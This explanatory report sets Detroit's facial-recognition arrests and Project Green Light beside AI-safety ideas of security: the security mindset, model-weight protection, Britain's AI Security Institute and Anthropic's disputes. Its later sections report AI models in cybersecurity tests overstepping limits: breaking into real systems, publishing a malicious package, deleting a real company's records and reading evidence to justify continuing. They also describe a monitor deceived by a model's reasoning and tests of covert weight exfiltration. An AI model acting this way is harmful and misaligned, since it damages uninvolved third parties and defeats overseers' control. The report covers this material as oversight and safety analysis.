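In January 2020, two months before the editors finished the issue, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams outside his home in front of his wife and young daughters. They held him for about 30 hours on suspicion of stealing watches from a shop in 2018, a theft he had not committed. *Facing Identity* (2024), a paper on face-based AI, says this may have been the first wrongful arrest caused by a facial recognition system and attributes it to Project Green Light.

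The second part of that description is doubtful. The shop's security contractor gave the police the footage, and the Michigan State Police ran the search, which matched a blurry still to an old driving licence photograph of Williams. The contractor's employee, who had seen the theft only on video, then picked him from a set of photographs. His arrest is strong evidence about facial recognition and the detectives who relied on it, but not about the green-light cameras. It also shows that the department did not keep its 2017 assurance, because stealing watches from a shop is not a violent crime.

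The later rules did not prevent another mistaken arrest. In February 2023 Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for a carjacking. Software had suggested her as a match, and the victim then chose her photograph from a line-up. The 2019 policy allowed the search because carjacking is a violent crime, and people had reviewed the match at several stages.

Human review failed in both cases for a similar reason. Facial recognition finds people who look like the person in the picture. If the police then put one of those people in a line-up, a witness may well choose the lookalike. The detective appears to have two pieces of evidence, a match and an identification, but the second depends on the first. Williams and Woodruff were both arrested, although no court convicted them, as supporters of the technology would point out. A rule about convictions does not prevent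 such arrests.

Williams sued with the help of the American Civil Liberties Union, and in June 2024 the city settled for $300,000 and new rules. Detroit police may no longer arrest someone solely because of a facial recognition result, or because of a line-up that directly follows one. Before they hold a line-up, they need independent and reliable evidence that links the suspect to the crime. The settlement also required training for officers and an audit of cases since 2017 in which the police had used facial recognition to obtain an arrest warrant. A federal court can enforce the terms for four years.

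These rules address the specific failure in the two cases, so they are more useful than a general promise of human review. They also support Goerzen and Coleman's claim, made about technology companies, that institutions change when outsiders demonstrate a harm those institutions cannot dismiss.

It is harder to say how often such errors happen. In a 2024 interview with the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, *Racial Disparities in Facial Recognition Technology Use in Policing*, Petty said that Detroit had nearly half of the country's known cases of police misidentifying someone with the technology. Only a handful of cases were known then, and people mostly learn of them through lawsuits, so Detroit's share may partly reflect how closely lawyers and journalists have looked at the city. The true number could be much higher everywhere, since suspects may never find out that police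 got their name from the software.

Petty's 2020 column also quotes Detroit's police chief admitting that the software was wrong up to 96 per cent of the time. The chief was describing what would happen if the police relied on the software alone. A search returns a list of similar faces even when the culprit's photograph is not in the database, so most of the names on it are bound to be wrong. The figure is a good reason not to treat a match as an identification, but it doesn't mean that 96 per cent of the resulting arrests were mistaken.

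The claim of racial bias has better support. In December 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology reported that many algorithms produced false matches for Black and Asian faces ten to a hundred times as often as for white ones, though the most accurate algorithms showed much smaller differences. Nearly 80 per cent of Detroit's residents are Black, so the city would have been a bad place to use one of the less accurate algorithms. The Detroit Community Technology Project, where Petty worked, made this point when it asked what place the technology had in a majority-Black city.

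### Harm without error

All of this evidence concerns mistakes, which can become rarer. The Williams case would not count against a future product that identified everyone correctly, but Petty's distinction would still apply, because the people it identified would still be under surveillance. *Facing Identity* presents this as a disagreement among critics of the technology. The computer scientist Joy Buolamwini wrote in 2019 that more inclusive training images could reduce bias, and she also called for limits on harmful uses. Activists such as Petty reply that adding more Black faces to the data would lead to more surveillance of Black communities.

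The activists' concern applies to Summit Medical Center, a reproductive health clinic in Detroit that became a Green Light partner in December 2016. A report by Georgetown Law's Center on Privacy and Technology includes a picture of the clinic and describes the sign on its wall, which tells the public that police headquarters views the video. The cameras may well protect patients and staff, because such clinics have often been targets of violence. But a patient may want nobody to know about the visit, and a perfectly accurate system would be more likely to reveal it than a poor one. The same is true for churchgoers and for anyone who attends a meeting that the police dislike.

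Surveillance in rented housing raises a related problem of consent. Baker (2025), in *Speculative Criminality at Home*, studies Green Light in Detroit's rental buildings and argues that this police surveillance bypasses tenants' rights. Tenants have to pass the camera at their front door every day and can't avoid it the way a driver can by choosing another petrol station.

The evidence for this second objection is weaker than the evidence of error. It consists mainly of residents' accounts and examples of what the police could do. The Williams case documents an error, but there is no comparable case of Detroit police correctly identifying a clinic patient and harming them. The size of the harm is therefore very uncertain, though the objection could still be right, because people who avoid a clinic or a meeting leave no record of doing so.

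The two objections also call for different remedies. Stricter rules on line-ups are a sensible answer to wrongful arrests, and a reformer could accept facial recognition under the terms of the 2024 settlement. In the column, Petty demanded a ban, which San Francisco, Oakland and Somerville, Massachusetts, had already adopted in 2019. An abolitionist might consider the settlement partly harmful because it makes the technology easier to defend.

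American law has so far helped people whom the police misidentify more than people who object to accurate surveillance. Williams could point to an arrest without good cause. The second group has to rely on the Fourth Amendment's ban on unreasonable searches, one of the legal routes Roennecke considers. Courts have traditionally held that people have little right to privacy in what they do in public. In 2018, however, the Supreme Court ruled that the police generally need a warrant to obtain a long record of a phone's movements, even though many of them took place in public. A camera network that could follow one person across Detroit for weeks would produce a similar record. The police would come much closer to having such a network if they started using the live scanning that the city bought in 2017.

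## What "security" means in the issue and in AI safety

Petty would object to a camera network that could follow one person across Detroit for weeks precisely because it would be doing what its engineers designed it to do. AI safety deals more often with systems that do something their engineers did not intend. The field covers research and policy meant to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, whether by accident, through misuse or by pursuing unintended goals. People in the field may use "security" to mean designing systems that withstand unforeseen failures, protecting AI models from theft, or defending a country against attacks made with AI. The magazine's editorial and the two essays don't discuss AI safety, so the comparisons that follow are this report's own.

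### Designing for failures nobody has foreseen

The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky took the phrase "security mindset" from the security specialist Bruce Schneier. Yudkowsky's *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017) is a dialogue in which a security professional explains why secure software is hard to write. A program that accepts one kilobyte of input, or 8,000 bits, has 2⁸⁰⁰⁰ possible inputs, which is about 10²⁴⁰⁰. If 10¹⁰⁰ of them make the program misbehave, a random input has one chance in 10²³⁰⁰ of doing so. Testing a billion random inputs a second would almost certainly not reveal the fault before the end of the universe. But an attacker who understands the program may work out a bad input and send it straight away.

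The professional adds that the attacker's search matters more than the hostility behind it. Any process that selects strongly for one result can push a system into states its designers never imagined. A lesson about hackers may therefore apply to AI, since a capable AI system could carry out such a search with no hostile person involved.

Yudkowsky contrasts the security mindset with "ordinary paranoia", which means imagining attacks and blocking them one by one. Suppose a computer keeps its users' passwords in a file. An ordinarily paranoid programmer hides the file, then encrypts it, then hides the key. Someone with a security mindset asks what happens if the attacker reads the disk anyway, and stores only a one-way hash of each password, a scrambled version that the computer can check but can't turn back into the original. The defence no longer depends on keeping the file secret. Hashes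 can still fail, as when the L0pht recovered Windows passwords from weak hashes in the 1990s, so a good designer adds other defences.

Yudkowsky concludes that AI designers should measure a system's progress rather than bet on how fast it will improve. The system should stop after a set amount of improvement until a programmer has checked what changed. An operator should also have to approve new abilities before the system uses them, because a person watching with a stop button may react too slowly.

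The main attraction of this argument is that it doesn't depend on forecasts of what AI will do. But hashing was a known solution to a well-understood problem, and AI has no equivalent yet. Engineers train large models instead of writing their behaviour line by line, so they can't simply leave out the dangerous part. They can still limit what a model is allowed to access.

### Protecting the models

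A model's weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how it responds. Anyone who copies them can run the model on their own computers, without the filters and monitoring that the developer applies to customers. So even people who don't care about the developer's profits have a reason to want the weights protected.

An AI system could also steal the weights. According to *Our Research Agenda*, the AI Security Institute, a British government body, has built a test of whether a model can copy out weights during a legitimate task without another model noticing. The institute also plans to test whether AI systems could break into a developer's computers, or plant flaws in its code that weaken the protection of the weights.

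Securing the weights limits who can use a model, but not what its owner does with it. It also doesn't help with open models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download.

### Defending the country

In October 2026 Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said he wanted the country to be among the hardest to attack with AI. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) reports that two pilot projects with advanced AI had helped find and fix more than a thousand potential vulnerabilities in government systems. Officials had also begun planning for incidents involving AI agents, which carry out complex tasks with little supervision, because such incidents could spread faster and further than the emergencies governments usually prepare for.

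British prime minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee on 30 November that there had been more AI-assisted cyberattacks that month than in the previous six months combined, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). He also said there was evidence that AI had assisted an attack that forced services at the work and pensions ministry offline.

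An attack on a hospital or a benefits office hurts people who can do little to protect themselves, and the magazine's editors could hardly object to preventing one. But they might ask what else the state does with the same skills, since governments have also used hacking tools against dissidents.

### The renaming of the AI Safety Institute

The AI Security Institute began in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. On 14 February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, announced the new name at the Munich Security Conference. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* listed the subjects the institute would cover, including the use of AI to develop chemical and biological weapons, carry out cyberattacks, and commit fraud and child sexual abuse. A new team would study criminal misuse with the Home Office, and the institute would work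 with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory. The institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech".

Kyle insisted that the work would not change, and the institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, said that it had focused on security from the start. Ten days later, Kyle told the House of Commons that the name better reflected priorities the staff had always had, according to Parallel Parliament (2025), a website that republishes parliamentary records. Kyle (2025) wrote in a letter the same day that the department was addressing bias through other programmes, such as its Fairness Innovation Challenge. Bias therefore remained a government concern, but it was not a focus of the institute, which can test companies' models before release.

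Critics doubted that so little had changed. The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* quoted Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of data and AI. The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* criticised the change from the left. AI Now, a New York group that studies the power of technology companies, saw the partnership with the defence laboratory as a sign that the government was turning towards military and national security uses of AI. It added that these uses could themselves threaten national security because advanced models have security weaknesses.

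AI safety researchers have an answer to part of this, though they weren't responding to AI Now. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who sits on the institute's advisory board, led the 2025 *International AI Safety Report*. Kyle's letter cites the report's warning that, without human checks, danger may come from the models themselves as well as from people who misuse them. If so, somebody in government needs to study the models closely, whatever one thinks of the armed forces. This doesn't answer AI Now's objection to military use, but it is a good reason not to see the whole institute as a branch of the defence ministry.

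The institute's current remit supports that reading. The AI Security Institute still lists alignment (how reliably AI systems behave as intended) and control (how people can oversee systems that don't). It also studies AI's influence on people's views and its effects on society. In a letter that Burnham quoted to the committee, the institute warned that AI's abilities could outgrow human oversight, while stressing that this was highly uncertain. The institute's work is broader than its new name suggests, but bias is still not on the list, so software that falsely matches Black faces, one of the main worries in Detroit, would probably be someone else's responsibility.

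### Whom security protects and who decides

The issue's idea of security differs from those in AI safety because the editors ask whom security is for and what it protects them from, and Goerzen and Coleman are concerned with who chooses the remedy.

| Use of "security" | Whom it protects | Where the danger comes from | Who decides on the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The magazine's issue | People whom companies, police and governments leave exposed | Powerful institutions and profitable products, including products that work as designed | Institutions under pressure from activists, civil rights groups and independent researchers |
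| Security mindset | Anyone the system could harm | Mistaken assumptions and strong searches for a result | The system's designers and operators |
| Protection of models | Developers directly, the public indirectly | Thieves, and possibly AI systems | Developers, with advice from government testers |
| National defence | A country's residents and institutions | Hostile states, criminals and AI systems that escape control | Ministers, officials and legislators |

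The magazine and AI safety differ most over who decides. In Yudkowsky's example, an operator approves the AI's new abilities, and the magazine's editors would want to know who employs the operator. The AI Security Institute gives the public some say because it answers to elected ministers. But Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, point out that it has no legal power to make companies share their models and relies on the companies' goodwill. The L0pht was in a stronger position in the 1990s because anyone with a copy of Windows could test it, whereas testing an unreleased AI model requires the developer's permission.

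### A face recognition system that works

Suppose a face recognition system identified people of every race equally well, encrypted its database and resisted every attempt to fool it or break in. It could pass a demanding technical review, but the issue's critics could still oppose it, and abolitionists certainly would, because each technical improvement makes things worse for someone like the patient at the Detroit clinic.

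A security specialist could reach the same conclusion by adding the police to the threat model. The database of faces then becomes a danger, and the best design may be to keep no such database, much as the best password system stores no passwords. This reasoning uses Yudkowsky's own method to protect the patient instead of the police department. The security mindset is therefore compatible with the issue's politics, but a designer can't use it to decide whose safety to start from.

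### When nobody intended the harm

Other dangers are harder to attribute to anyone's intentions. In September 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published an assessment of four incidents in which its models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests. Each test, built by an outside partner, asked a model to retrieve a secret from a fictional target. According to the instructions, the model had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it connected. The instructions also didn't specify which systems the model could attack.

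Claude Mythos 5 went furthest, registering an account at PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software, and publishing a malicious package there. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target and deleted records. A third, an internal research model, stopped once its reasoning identified the target as real, but kept attacking in most reruns.

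Anthropic had first reported three of the incidents in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), where it treated them as closer to operational failures because the models had written in their reasoning that the internet was simulated. By September Anthropic thought it had trusted that reasoning too much. Its researchers restarted Mythos 5 from points in the original run and added clearer signs that the internet was real. The model acknowledged more possible harm but stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted evidence in ways that justified its actions and had pursued the task recklessly. It found no goal beyond the assigned exercise and no attempt to hide anything.

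In a later simulated version of such a test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 30 per cent for two newer models. The lower figure is hard to interpret because, in a related replication, the newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated.

The issue's approach explains part of what happened. Anthropic chose to run the models without their usual safeguards, as is standard in such tests, and the owners of the attacked systems had no say in the risk. But neither Anthropic nor its partner wanted the attacks, and a critic who looked only for the motive of the models' owner would miss why the models kept going. "Abuse" also describes the events poorly, because no person was using the models to cause harm. In runs that each lasted about 10 to 34 hours, the models searched for any way to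 finish their exercise, which is much closer to the danger Yudkowsky described.

Anthropic believes that properly isolated tests would have prevented all four incidents, but isolation can't be the whole remedy. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate case, reported by the AI Security Institute, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions after testers deliberately gave it internet access.

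The four incidents also support Goerzen and Coleman's case for independent outsiders. Most of what the public knows about them comes from Anthropic, whose models caused them and which had to correct its first explanation. The company has agreed to let METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigate with wide access to records and staff. Automated checks can't fully replace outside review. One of Anthropic's new monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 attack because it read the model's reasoning and accepted the claim that nothing was real.

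### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic's 2026 dispute with the US Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, involved worries about both unreliable AI and powerful institutions. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), the company's chief executive refused to let the department use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person involved. Amodei objected to the weapons mainly because current AI is too unreliable, so better technology might remove that objection. His objection to surveillance would remain even if the technology worked perfectly. The government can already buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and AI could combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life.

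This is very close to the argument against accurate face recognition, but Amodei agrees with the issue's critics on little else. He supported lawful foreign intelligence work and partly autonomous weapons, and thought that fully autonomous weapons might eventually be critical to national defence. His limit on surveillance protects people in the United States and does little for anyone abroad.

The Pentagon denied wanting either of the forbidden uses. Fortune's *Dario Amodei says he cannot in good conscience bow to Pentagon’s demands* (2026) reported that its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the military had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in weapons that operate without human involvement. The military wanted permission to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Parnell said no company would dictate how the military makes operational decisions, according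 to Common Dreams, a left-wing news site. This is a serious argument, because an elected government answers to voters and a company's chief executive does not. Amodei accepted that military decisions belong to the government, but replied that some mass surveillance is lawful only because legislation has not caught up with AI, so a promise to obey the law would not rule it out.

On 4 March Anthropic received a letter designating it a supply chain risk, Amodei (2026) wrote in *Where things stand with the Department of War*. He said the government had never applied that label to an American company. Anthropic sued. In August a federal judge in California found one designation to be "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). In September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation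 made under a different law. The majority was concerned that overly constrained models might shut down unexpectedly and cause military operations to fail (Reuters, 2026, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*). The judges also thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would alter Claude to block uses the contract allowed (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

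Amodei thus regards the restriction as protection for the public, while the Pentagon treats it as a weakness in its supply chain. Both sides can say they are defending security, but neither gives the people who might be under surveillance a say in the decision. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought in November that it probably would. Even a victory there would settle only whether the Pentagon could lawfully blacklist the company. Congress would still have to decide how far the government may use AI to watch Americans.
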